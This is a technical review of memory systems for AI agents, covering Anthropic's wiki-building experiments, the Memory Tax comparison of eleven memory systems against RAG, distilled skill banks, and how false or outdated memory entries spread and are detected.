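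Loading more text takes up space in every session and carries any error in that text into every session too. Claude may also ignore some of it. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model follows long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. During a dream, Claude can move details to lower layers and leave a link to them.

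### A wiki for 350,000 files

Anthropic's largest experiment used documents instead of past tasks. The documents came from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic acquired in May 2026, and included about 350,000 files with 420 million tokens. In up to 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files and built a wiki, writing linked pages, merging duplicates and checking statements against the originals. Each session continued from the last, and the agents tracked their work in a shared log.

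The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured the share of the grading criteria that the answers met:

| What Claude could use | After 2 sessions of dreaming | After 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Wiki and search | 54% | 61% |
| Search only | 53% | 53% |

More dreaming clearly produced a more useful wiki, but even the largest one was worse on its own than searching the original files. Combined with search, it added eight points, but that is only about two of the 25 questions, so the gain could be chance.

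The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question when Claude used it with search. Whether this outweighs the tokens used for dreaming depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, and those tokens cost the same as the ones saved, it would take 6,400 questions to break even. A company whose employees consult the same documents every day might ask that many, but someone with 25 questions would be better off using search alone.

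This experiment is closer to the summary trees of RAPTOR and MemWalker than to memory of past tasks, because the agents built the wiki from existing documents. Like those trees, the wiki brings together facts from different places. On 24 questions about a company merger, more than half of which required several documents, Claude scored 87% when it consulted a wiki and 73% with search alone. The merger files were part of a test that used Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work.

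On another legal task, the wiki gave no clear gain over search, because Claude could usually find each required point in a single document. In one case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which would take a model longer to read than the originals.

Better instructions for building a wiki can improve the work based on it. In a task about a company acquisition, Claude had to write a memo on the terms of a set of contracts. Several agents entered those terms in one shared table and overwrote one another's work, so some terms went missing. The memo covered 41 of the 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions. In the new wiki, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. The memo based on this wiki covered more of the facts.

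This fits ACE's evidence that local edits are safer than repeated changes to one shared text. It also shows a limit to Anthropic's advice to leave memory decisions to the model. A general instruction was enough for the database task, but here the agents needed to know that contract terms mattered most. Since Claude revised the instructions after seeing what the memo had missed, the improvement may be smaller on other contracts.

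All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models and memory system. By contrast, in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) describes an agent at another company, Hatchery, that searches its own event logs when a question arrives. Kumar reports that dreaming did not improve on searching those logs when the model was strong. Hatchery was also testing its own approach, but its result is a reason to doubt that a capable model needs rewritten notes when it can search the full logs.

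## The Memory Tax study: distilled entries against raw history

Kumar's result came from one company's agent. *Memory Tax*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Illinois and four other institutions, made the comparison on a larger scale. It tested eleven memory systems against a search of the raw history to see whether writing and organising memory improves the answers. Only three of the papers behind these systems and five other well-known ones had reported a comparison with RAG, not counting HippoRAG2, which began as a RAG system.

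### How the comparison worked

The questions came from three benchmarks, with histories typically 115,000 to 140,000 tokens long. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own set of about 50 chat sessions, only a few of which contain the evidence. The researchers also used 934 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, about preferences that a simulated user revealed indirectly, and 1,557 questions from MINT-Eval, whose records are full of similar and changing facts, such as code commits and revisions of Wikipedia articles.

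The Memory Tax study ran every system with two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, and with GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model set to low reasoning effort. In nine of the systems, the same model wrote the memory and answered the questions. The other two, Mem-T and Memory-R2, come with their own trained models for managing memory. To keep costs down, the study tested Luna on only 100 of the LongMemEval questions.

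The systems differ in how much they rewrite. HippoRAG2 keeps the raw passages and adds a graph that links them. A-MEM keeps each message with a description of it, and MemoryOS also appears to keep most turns intact. The other eight store model-written text. MAGMA rewrites the conversation one turn at a time, while SimpleMem, MemOS, LightMem, OpenViking, PlugMem, Mem-T and Memory-R2 convert it into short facts, notes or profiles.

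The baseline in *Memory Tax* is a fairly strong version of RAG, although the paper calls it naive. The program searched chunks of about 1,000 characters by keywords and by embeddings, and a small reranking model then picked the best half of the results. In a two-round variant, the answering model checked whether these chunks were enough and could search again with a new query.

The extra search steps made a large difference on LongMemEval. With Qwen3.6-27B, embedding search alone scored 72.6%, and nine of the eleven memory systems beat it. The full one-round baseline scored 77.6%, and only three beat it. So the memory systems' apparent failure on this test is partly due to the baseline's better search, which developers could also add to their memory systems. On the other two benchmarks, the choice of search method changed the number of systems that beat the baseline by only one or two.

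Ten retrieved items might be a few hundred tokens in one system and tens of thousands in another, so the researchers let nearly every system retrieve at least as large a share of its store as one-round RAG did. This usually meant retrieving more items than the system's default.

However, equal shares of two stores can be very different amounts of text. In the LongMemEval test with Luna, LightMem condensed each history to about 9,700 tokens and retrieved 3.5% of that, about 340 tokens per question. One-round RAG retrieved 1.9% of 122,500 tokens, about 2,300. With that many tokens, LightMem could have retrieved nearly a quarter of its store. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against Thought-Retriever's main argument, that distilled entries fit more into a fixed space. It is fairer to most of the other systems, because only LightMem, OpenViking and MemOS cut the history to less than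 half its length, and Mem-T's store was four times as long as the raw one.

### Nine wins out of 99

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. "Evidence only" means the model received just the raw turns containing the answer.

| | LongMemEval, Qwen 27B | LongMemEval, Luna | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen 27B | PersonaMem-v2, Luna | MINT-Eval, Qwen 27B | MINT-Eval, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
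| Evidence only | 84.6 | 92.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Full history | 68.4 | 84.0 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 28.7 | 39.7 |
| RAG, one round | 77.6 | 82.0 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| RAG, two rounds | 81.4 | 90.0 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 33.1 | 34.5 |
| A-MEM | 79.4 | 84.0 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| HippoRAG2 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 23.5 | 27.8 |
| MemOS | 76.6 | 78.0 | 50.2 | 41.7 | 19.7 | 30.3 |
| SimpleMem | 73.6 | 84.0 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
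| PlugMem | 75.8 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| Mem-T | 75.0 | 78.0 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| OpenViking | 58.8 | 63.0 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 18.6 | 24.2 |

The Memory Tax study tested eleven memory systems on three benchmarks with three models, producing 99 results. Only 9 of them beat two-round RAG, though this comparison puts the memory systems at a disadvantage because many would probably have improved with a second search too. Twenty-two of the 99 results beat one-round RAG, and 2 tied with it.

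Five of the 9 wins came on PersonaMem-v2, four on MINT-Eval and none on LongMemEval. Eight of the nine were by systems that store distilled text. Seven were by 2 points or less, and the table has no margins of error, so some of those may be due to chance. The two largest were on MINT-Eval with Luna, where PlugMem led by 3.3 points and Mem-T by 3.9, but Luna scored higher than either when it read the whole history.

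Averaged over the three models, A-MEM and HippoRAG2, which keep the original text, came closest to two-round RAG on LongMemEval, while Mem-T and PlugMem did best on MINT-Eval. This suggests that distillation hurts performance most when the answer is a stated fact and can help when facts keep changing. But most of the systems that distill did badly on MINT-Eval as well.

Memory also used far more tokens. For the PersonaMem-v2 questions with Qwen3.6-27B, one-round RAG used 2.8 million tokens and A-MEM used 118 million, mostly to update older notes. Asking more questions about the same histories wouldn't have closed the gap, because A-MEM also used more tokens than RAG to answer each one.

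### Benefit, tax and net value

Two systems with similar scores may answer quite different questions correctly. The researchers therefore compared each memory system with one-round RAG, question by question. The memory benefit is the share of questions that the memory system gets right and RAG gets wrong. The memory tax is the share that RAG gets right and the memory system gets wrong. The net value is the difference, which equals the difference in accuracy:

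net value = benefit − tax = accuracy with memory − accuracy with RAG

With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, SimpleMem scored 73.6% and one-round RAG 77.6%, so the net value was −4.0 points. The tax was 12.0 points, so the benefit must have been 8.0. These are the corresponding numbers of questions, out of 500:

| | SimpleMem right | SimpleMem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RAG right | 328 | 60 |
| RAG wrong | 40 | 72 |

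SimpleMem missed 60 questions that RAG answered correctly and correctly answered 40 that RAG missed. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Choosing the correct answer whenever either method produced one would have given 428 correct answers, or 85.6%.

The two methods differed even more on PersonaMem-v2. MemoryOS had a tax of 17.1 points and a benefit of 18.5, for a net value of only 1.4. Some of both the tax and the benefit must be due to chance, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

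Memory-R2 splits conversations into one-line facts, which can help or hurt the model's answers. When a user asked how many properties she had viewed before making an offer on a townhouse, each viewing had its own short entry, and the model counted all four. RAG found only one. Another user had mentioned that 500 points at FreshMart would get her a $5 discount on her next purchase. Memory-R2 recorded that she liked the offer but left out the amount, and the model later told her the discount was $1.

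### Where the losses come from

Some evidence disappears when the model writes the entry. To measure this, the researchers skipped the search and gave the answering model exactly the entries that came from the relevant turns. If it still did worse than with the raw turns, the loss came from writing the entries. It did clearly worse with entries from SimpleMem, OpenViking and Memory-R2 on LongMemEval, and from PlugMem on PersonaMem-v2.

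People also compared 500 raw turns with the entries made from them. MemoryOS preserved everything in 98% of the turns, PlugMem in 80% and Memory-R2 in 73%. Even a small change can be enough to prevent a correct answer. For example, one user said that a new laptop backpack had "arrived on 1/20", but SimpleMem recorded that she started using it on 20 January, so an agent can't work out from that entry how long the delivery took.

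Other evidence survives but becomes harder to find. When given the right entries, the model answered almost as well from MAGMA's or LightMem's text as from the raw turns, but it did much worse with the normal search. The researchers saw three reasons. A system may scatter one turn over several entries, bury a fact in a long profile, or reword the fact so that it no longer resembles the question. LightMem scattered turns on PersonaMem-v2, where each relevant turn ended up in nearly six entries. Rewording can also help, as in the invented entry about Bellamy's, but in these tests RAG usually found more of the evidence in the first search.

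A third weakness appears when the answering model changes, as it may when a memory outlasts the model that wrote it. The researchers built each memory with all three models, then had each model answer from each memory. Many of the memory systems lost more accuracy than RAG did when a weaker model answered. A stronger model didn't always help. When Luna replaced Qwen3.6-27B, PlugMem's score on LongMemEval fell from 75.8% to 70.0% while one-round RAG's rose, although Luna answered fewer questions.

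### Do the benchmarks favour raw text?

The Memory Tax study argues that many memory benchmarks mostly test direct recall, which leaves memory little room to improve on search. Its evidence is a deliberately crude program that takes the two rarest words in the question, finds chunks that contain them, and picks among those chunks at random. With Qwen3.6-27B, the program scored over 50% on 6 of 15 benchmarks. On LoCoMo, the main test in the original A-MEM paper, it scored 58.8%, compared with 75.3% for one-round RAG.

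The argument fits LongMemEval well. Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.6% when given only the relevant evidence, so two-round RAG was within about three points of the score a perfect search would give. A memory system could hardly have beaten RAG by much, and any loss was sure to be visible.

A lack of room for improvement can't explain the results on PersonaMem-v2 or MINT-Eval. On PersonaMem-v2, the same model scored 72.9% when given the evidence and 48.7% with two-round RAG, which left 24 points to gain. The best memory system gained only 1.5 points, even though the questions concern implicit preferences, which distilled entries are supposed to capture. On MINT-Eval, nothing scored above 40%, and most of the systems still fell behind.

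Much of what people want from an assistant is also direct recall, such as the amount of a discount. The researchers accept this, and recommend adding harder tests and always reporting a RAG score next to the memory system's.

### Two ways to reduce the tax

One remedy is to search the raw history as well as the memory, and let the reranking model choose from both sets of results. The researchers tried this on three systems with Qwen3.6-27B:

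| | LongMemEval, memory only | LongMemEval, with raw history | PersonaMem-v2, memory only | PersonaMem-v2, with raw history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 73.6 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
| MemoryOS | 73.4 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Mem-T | 75.0 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 49.0 |

SimpleMem's tax on LongMemEval fell from 12.0 to 5.2 points, its benefit rose from 8.0 to 10.4, and it finished 1.4 points above two-round RAG. All three systems also beat two-round RAG on PersonaMem-v2, where MemoryOS scored 53.0%, higher than any of the eleven systems had scored with that model. Part of the gain may come from having more candidates to choose from. But the combination beat memory alone in all six cases and one-round RAG in five, so the entries seem to have added something that the raw text didn't. Thought-Retriever has always searched chunks and thoughts together, and Anthropic's wiki was likewise most useful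 when combined with a search of the original files.

The other remedy is to save each question along with the evidence the program found for it. If the program needed a deep search to find a fact, it can then retrieve that fact directly for a similar question. Thought-Retriever does nearly the same thing, but saves a rewritten answer. On PersonaMem-v2, saving the evidence added 0.1 points for SimpleMem, 0.9 for MemoryOS and 3.6 for Mem-T. SimpleMem's tax rose slightly. The method can't help on LongMemEval because each history has only one question.

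The gains are small, apparently because too few of the roughly 25 questions per user in PersonaMem-v2 overlap. Any system that depends on earlier questions could have the same problem.

### Lessons and raw attempts

In addition to conversations, *Memory Tax* tested experiential memory on six sets of agent tasks, using only the small Qwen3.5-4B model. Each system learned from training tasks, and the researchers then froze its memory. Here, naive RAG retrieved the raw trajectories of the two most similar past tasks. Memᵖ writes step-by-step workflows, ReasoningBank writes strategies, G-Memory combines insights with condensed trajectories, and SkillPro maintains a pool of skills.

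| | No memory | Naive RAG | ReasoningBank | Memᵖ | G-Memory | SkillPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 47.0 |
| WebShop (web) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| Mind2Web (web) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 11.5 |
| AppWorld (apps) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
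| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 |

On web tasks, distilled advice was mostly less harmful to this small model than raw trajectories, but it rarely helped. Every kind of memory, including raw trajectories, made the agent worse on WebShop. Raw trajectories also made it worse on Mind2Web, where only ReasoningBank beat an agent with no memory, by 1.4 points. The researchers point to the web tasks as a success for distillation, and three of the four systems did beat naive RAG on each benchmark.

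Raw trajectories did best on code and tied with G-Memory for the best result on the app tasks. A past program shows the exact function names and input formats that a general strategy leaves out. G-Memory, which keeps some raw trajectories and some general strategies, did best on customer service.

Distillation did much better in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, HExA, practises on a set of tasks. After every few attempts, a model compares the successes with the failures and edits a list of common mistakes and a limited bank of skills, each with a condition for its use. The program ranks the skills by the success and efficiency of the attempts behind them.

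One of the tasks is a physics puzzle in which the agent drops a ball on a catapult to throw another ball at a target. After practice, the bank held a good starting position for the drop. It also held a warning that in some places a tiny change in height moves the landing point a long way, and advice to try the midpoint between the last two heights when that happens. On a new layout with the target at 3.50, the agent's first throw landed at 4.78 and its second, from a higher drop, landed at −0.92. Dropping from the midpoint landed the third throw at 3.29, which was close enough.

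A raw record of an old attempt contains the numbers that worked for a different layout. The general rule, which took several attempts to discover, also applies to new layouts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent solved 82.7% of new catapult puzzles using the skill bank, 62.9% using retrieved past attempts, and 11.0% without memory. The skill bank took up about a third as much of the context window as the retrieved attempts.

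The advantage held on four kinds of reasoning problem, which the researchers ran with the open model gpt-oss-120b:

| | No memory | Retrieved past attempts | Skill bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathGAP (arithmetic) | 51.0% | 56.0% | 86.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 56.0% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 26.3% | 37.7% | 52.0% |
| Matchstick arithmetic | 73.7% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Mean | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.4% |

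Distillation also saved tokens. Building and using the skill bank for the catapult puzzles took 8.6 million tokens, compared with 17.8 million for retrieved attempts. A short list of rules adds few tokens to each turn, and in this case writing the list didn't take many either.

However, the raw baseline was rather weak. In the physics puzzles, it contained only the last 12 steps of one successful and one failed attempt, whereas the skill bank drew on all the practice puzzles. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave models all of their raw trajectories, the trajectories beat ACE's playbook in three cases out of four. Chandra and colleagues have therefore shown that a summary of many attempts beats excerpts from two, which is useful when the full history doesn't fit in the context window.

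The skills also had to match the task. On an easier puzzle, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded 63.3% of the time without memory and 76.9% with matching skills. With skills from a different puzzle, it succeeded 27.9% of the time.

### Rewriting a model's reasoning

A reasoning model often produces thousands of words of working before it answers. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this working could help other models with new problems in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. They collected the working for 59,000 problems from an older Google model. A cheap model then rewrote each record in three ways: as a step-by-step procedure, as the central idea, and as a list of likely mistakes. Rewriting the whole collection in all three ways cost about $65.

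GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered new questions with the three most similar texts in their context windows. These are the averages over the three models, calculated from the published scores:

| Retrieved text | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 77.3 | 53.5 | 67.8 |
| Whole records | 77.8 | 75.4 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
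| Raw chunks | 85.6 | 78.6 | 55.9 | 73.4 |
| Procedure | 82.2 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 72.7 |
| Central idea | 85.0 | 80.0 | 54.9 | 73.3 |
| Likely mistakes | 83.9 | 78.4 | 54.4 | 72.3 |

Rewriting the records clearly improved on retrieving them whole, but so did cutting them into 512-token chunks, which requires no model. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that rewriting does consistently better than raw text. The best of the three rewrites beat raw chunks in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but a designer has to choose one rewrite in advance, and no single rewrite beat raw chunks in more than four. The strongest evidence for rewriting comes from the science questions, where the central-idea rewrite beat raw chunks by an average of 1.4 points.

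The study gives better support to the more basic idea of storing reasoning. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 86.7% with nothing retrieved, 91.7% when it retrieved chunks of a model's working, and 81.7% when it retrieved only the finished solutions. An entry that keeps a conclusion without the reasoning behind it may lose what would help on other problems.

### Searching the entry and reading the original

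A program can also use distilled text only for searching, and return the original text. Lewis (2026) tried this in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, using one developer's 4,182 conversations with the coding agent Claude Code. For each exchange, a small model wrote a sentence or two about what happened, added one distinguishing detail such as an error message, and assigned the exchange to a few topics. Ordinary code added the names of any files mentioned. The searchable text averaged 38 tokens per exchange, compared with 371 for the original.

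Lewis ran 201 queries and measured how high the first fully relevant result ranked. A query scores 1 if that result is first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, and the score is the average over all queries. The best search of the raw text scored 0.745 and the best search of the distilled text 0.717. Combining a keyword search of the raw text with an embedding search of the distilled text gave 0.759.

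Every keyword search in the comparison returned significantly less relevant results from the distilled text than from the raw history, but none of the embedding searches did. Keyword search depends heavily on rare words, and only about a quarter of the 15 rarest words in an exchange appeared in its summary. Embedding search can still match the meaning when those words are missing.

As in *Memory Tax*, the two kinds of search had similar scores but often succeeded on different queries. The best raw search put a fully relevant result first for 122 queries and the best distilled search for 119, but only 77 of those queries were the same. The raw search alone succeeded on 45 queries, and the distilled search alone on 42.

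These figures are rough because they come from one person's history, and the five small models that graded the results agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. Lewis also picked the best of many configurations, so the combined search's 0.014 lead could easily disappear on another set of queries.

The design addresses one of the main causes of the tax. If SimpleMem's note about the backpack had served only as an index, the model would still have read that the backpack "arrived on 1/20". A bad summary can still keep the search from finding an exchange, but once the program finds it, the model reads the original text. The originals take up about ten times as much of the context window as the summaries, so the program can return fewer of them.

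### Which questions suit which form

Raw text works better for questions about a particular amount, date or wording. One user had spent $60 on mugs for her coworkers and asked what each had cost. RAG found the message, and the model correctly answered $12. OpenViking had stored a budget of $10 to $20 per gift, which the assistant had suggested. Raw text is also better for code and tool use, because a nearly correct command usually fails.

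In Lewis's tests, searches for specific terms sometimes worked better on the distilled text than on the raw history, probably because a program had copied file names exactly into a separate list. Broad conceptual queries did slightly worse on the distilled text, although one might expect summaries to suit them.

Distilled text does better when no single passage contains the answer. PlugMem correctly worked out the average age of a user, her parents and her grandparents from facts in three sessions, while RAG missed some of the ages. Entries can also make an implied preference explicit or replace "three weeks ago" with a date. These gains help on individual questions, but the PersonaMem-v2 results show that current systems don't achieve them reliably enough to raise the overall score by much.

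MAGMA handled one request to forget something better than RAG did, but failed on another. A user asked an assistant to forget that he enjoyed science documentaries and later wanted something to watch on a flight. RAG retrieved an old recommendation along with the request to forget, and the model suggested *Cosmos*. MAGMA had stored that he didn't want science documentaries, and the model suggested a comedy. But when another user asked the assistant to forget a collection of antique maps, MAGMA's entry mentioned the maps again, and the model recommended more maps.

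For new tasks, lessons are most useful when the attempts are long and the details change but the underlying rule stays the same, as with the catapult. There is less reason to distill attempts into lessons if the new task closely resembles an old one or there is room for many raw attempts.

It is rarely possible to predict which kind of question a program will get. Storing the transcript costs little compared with generating the entries, so there is little reason to delete it from a system that already writes them.

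## False and outdated entries

A saved transcript makes it possible to correct a false entry, but only after someone notices the error. Unlike a wrong answer, which usually does harm only once, a false entry can mislead the agent whenever a similar question arises, and the model may treat it as evidence when it writes new entries.

Suppose a user is planning a family lunch and tells an assistant, "No walnut cake, please. Sam had an awful time with it last year." The model stores an entry:

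> Sam is allergic to nuts.

In fact, Sam broke a tooth on a piece of shell. In May, the user asks for a menu for his birthday. The program retrieves the entry, the model suggests a menu without nuts, and the user likes it. The model then writes:

> The user serves nut-free food at parties.

In June, she asks what to bake for the school fair. The program retrieves the entry about parties, and the model suggests plain flapjacks and writes:

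> The user bakes without nuts.

The memory now holds three entries that seem to support one another, though all of them rest on one remark about a cake. In July, the user mentions the tooth. The program may well delete the entry about the allergy, but the other two don't mention Sam, so a search for entries that conflict with this news could easily miss them. Listing each entry's root sources, as Thought-Retriever does, would help because all three lists would include the remark about the cake. Outsiders can also plant false entries, which can spread in the same way.

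### Copying old mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how errors spread in three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Their memories held past tasks with the agents' outputs, not distilled entries, and the program retrieved similar tasks as examples to follow. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers varied what it could add:

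| What the agent added | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored every output than when they stored nothing new. The agents tended to copy retrieved outputs, including their mistakes, and copied more closely the more the new task resembled the retrieved one.

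To isolate the effect of those mistakes, the researchers gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, or everything a model approved, the performance gap between the two versions widened as the tasks went on. This is good evidence that errors accumulate, because both versions retrieved the same examples.

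In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested distilled advice. Their agent wrote guidance from past trajectories before a task. After the task, it either discarded the guidance, as AdaMEM does, or stored it for later tasks.

| Tasks completed | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| WebShop, Llama-4-Scout | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
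| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

With Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance wiped out the benefit of having a memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost much less.

Wang and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call error reproduction. A bad rule influences the agent's actions, the trajectory records them, and a model that later reads the trajectory writes the same rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't change the trajectory. In the example, the nut-free menus would still be in the transcripts after the program deleted all three entries, and a model rereading them might again conclude that the family avoids nuts.

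The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that storing guidance did harm. The researchers flagged an entry if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the entry than when it didn't. In most settings, entries with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since the agent might retrieve both an entry and its ancestor mainly on tasks it tends to fail.

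### Errors in writing and updating entries

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to find the stage at which memory systems go wrong. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, averaging about 160,000 tokens per user, and labelled some 15,000 facts that a system should store or update. They checked each memory after every session instead of only asking questions at the end. GPT-4o graded the results.

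The conversations also contained traps, in which the assistant said something false that the user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant told a user that her friends Linda and Mark had supported her. The user thanked it and spoke of Linda and Joseph, but the system stored the name Mark.

| | Facts stored | Traps avoided | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
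| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

MemOS stored the most true facts but also failed on more than half of the traps. Memobase avoided most of the traps, probably because it stored so little.

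Systems missed updates far more often than they got them wrong. Wrong updates never exceeded 1.2% of the updates a system should have made, but a system that rarely updated anything would have a low rate on this measure even if many of its updates were wrong. Of the updates Memobase made, about one in ten was wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for MemOS. A missed update doesn't always leave an outdated entry, because the system may never have stored the old fact. Chen, Niu and colleagues think failure to store the old fact was the main reason for the misses.

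When the researchers padded each history with irrelevant chat to a million tokens, Mem0's share of correct updates fell from 25.5% to 1.5%, while MemOS's rose slightly. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so an independent replication would be useful.

### When a fact changes

An entry can also be correct when the model writes it and false a month later. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines an entry as stale when a newer record has withdrawn the entry's claim. The entry's link to its source is still correct, so someone who checks it against its root sources will find it well supported. They will discover the problem only by looking for newer records on the same question.

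A model does not always prefer the newer of two conflicting entries. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports a test with 100 facts, 50 of which the researchers revised. With both versions in memory, the small model Qwen3-8B gave the outdated value 53% of the time and the current one 33%. When the program automatically retired old versions, the model gave the current value 79% of the time and the outdated one 9%. Llama-3.1-8B did better with both versions present, giving the current value 70% of the time. Retiring old versions eliminated its outdated answers but lowered its correct ones to 59%, even when the researchers supplied perfect links between versions.

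Reading the whole history doesn't necessarily help a small model. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Qwen-3.5-9B chose a particular outdated answer 61% to 66% of the time, whether it read the full history, searched it by keyword, or used Mem0 or another memory system.

How an entry presents a change may affect how accurately a model answers questions about it. *Ground Truth First* compared separate dated versions of a fact with a prose history, such as "She lived in Leeds until March and now lives in York." The model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly from the prose and 72 from the separate versions, where old values sometimes misled it.

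A summary that a model rewrites after each episode can handle changes well, because the new value replaces the old one. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), such a summary let an agent complete between 70% and 100% of the hard tasks in three domains. Retrieval by embeddings did badly on those tasks because it had no rule for preferring newer entries. But memory that a model maintains itself seems to become less accurate as conversations get longer. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested a memory of this kind with a limited size. According to *Ground Truth First*, the memory's accuracy on changed facts fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations grew 24 times longer.

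Facts that depend on a changed fact are even harder to update. If a user moves to another city, the stored length of her commute is probably wrong too, even if she hasn't mentioned it. *MEME* tested six systems on 100 simulated histories with changes like this. On average, they correctly answered 2.9% of the questions that required working out the consequences of a change, and 1.4% of those that required recognising that an old answer was no longer certain. Most stronger models failed to close the gap.

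An agent may still be better off with an imperfect memory than with none. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a database whose structure changed partway through. Its average reward was 0.215 without memory and 0.500 with entries drawn from its trajectories. When it also queried the database to check its entries, the reward rose to 0.565. Much of what it had learned presumably still applied after the change.

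### Memory as Belief: estimating whether an entry helps

Two systems from October 2026 try to find bad entries from the results of an agent's later work. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, which estimates how likely an entry is to help with a particular task. These estimates depend on whether the agent got the right answer, whereas the scores that ExpeL and ACE keep for their entries record a model's opinion.

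BEAM's entries are short lessons like ReasoningBank's. For each new task, the program goes through five steps:

1. It finds the six entries most similar to the task.
2. A small language model, the estimator, reads the task with each entry and outputs two numbers. The number α stands for evidence that the entry will help, and β for evidence that it won't. The estimated chance of helping is α / (α + β). With no evidence, both numbers are 1 and the chance is one half.
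3. The program draws a random value for each entry from the Beta distribution with those two numbers. It combines this value with the similarity score and keeps up to three entries. Values for uncertain entries vary more, so an entry with little evidence still gets an occasional trial.
4. The agent attempts the task with these entries. The result, R, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
5. The agent repeats the task with each entry left out in turn, and the program trains the estimator on the results.

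If R₋ is the result without a particular entry, that entry's contribution is:

A = R − R₋

The program then calculates the value that the estimator should have predicted:

target = λ · (1 + A)/2 + (1 − λ) · (R + R̄)/2

R̄ is the average result of the reruns that kept the entry. The weight λ sets the balance between the entry's own contribution and the success of the groups it belonged to.

Suppose the agent fails with three entries, one of which is false. It succeeds when the program leaves out the false entry and fails when the program leaves out either of the others. With λ set to 0.5 for illustration, the targets are:

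| | A | R̄ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | 0 − 1 = −1 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0 = 0 |
| Each of the others | 0 − 0 = 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.375 |

If the estimator gave the false entry α = 3 and β = 1, its estimate was 0.75. Training penalises the squared error, here (0 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.56, which lowers the estimate for this entry and for similar combinations of task and entry, whereas a textbook update of a Beta distribution would just add 1 to β. The program also trains the estimator to rank helpful entries above unhelpful ones and to avoid confidence that the results don't support.

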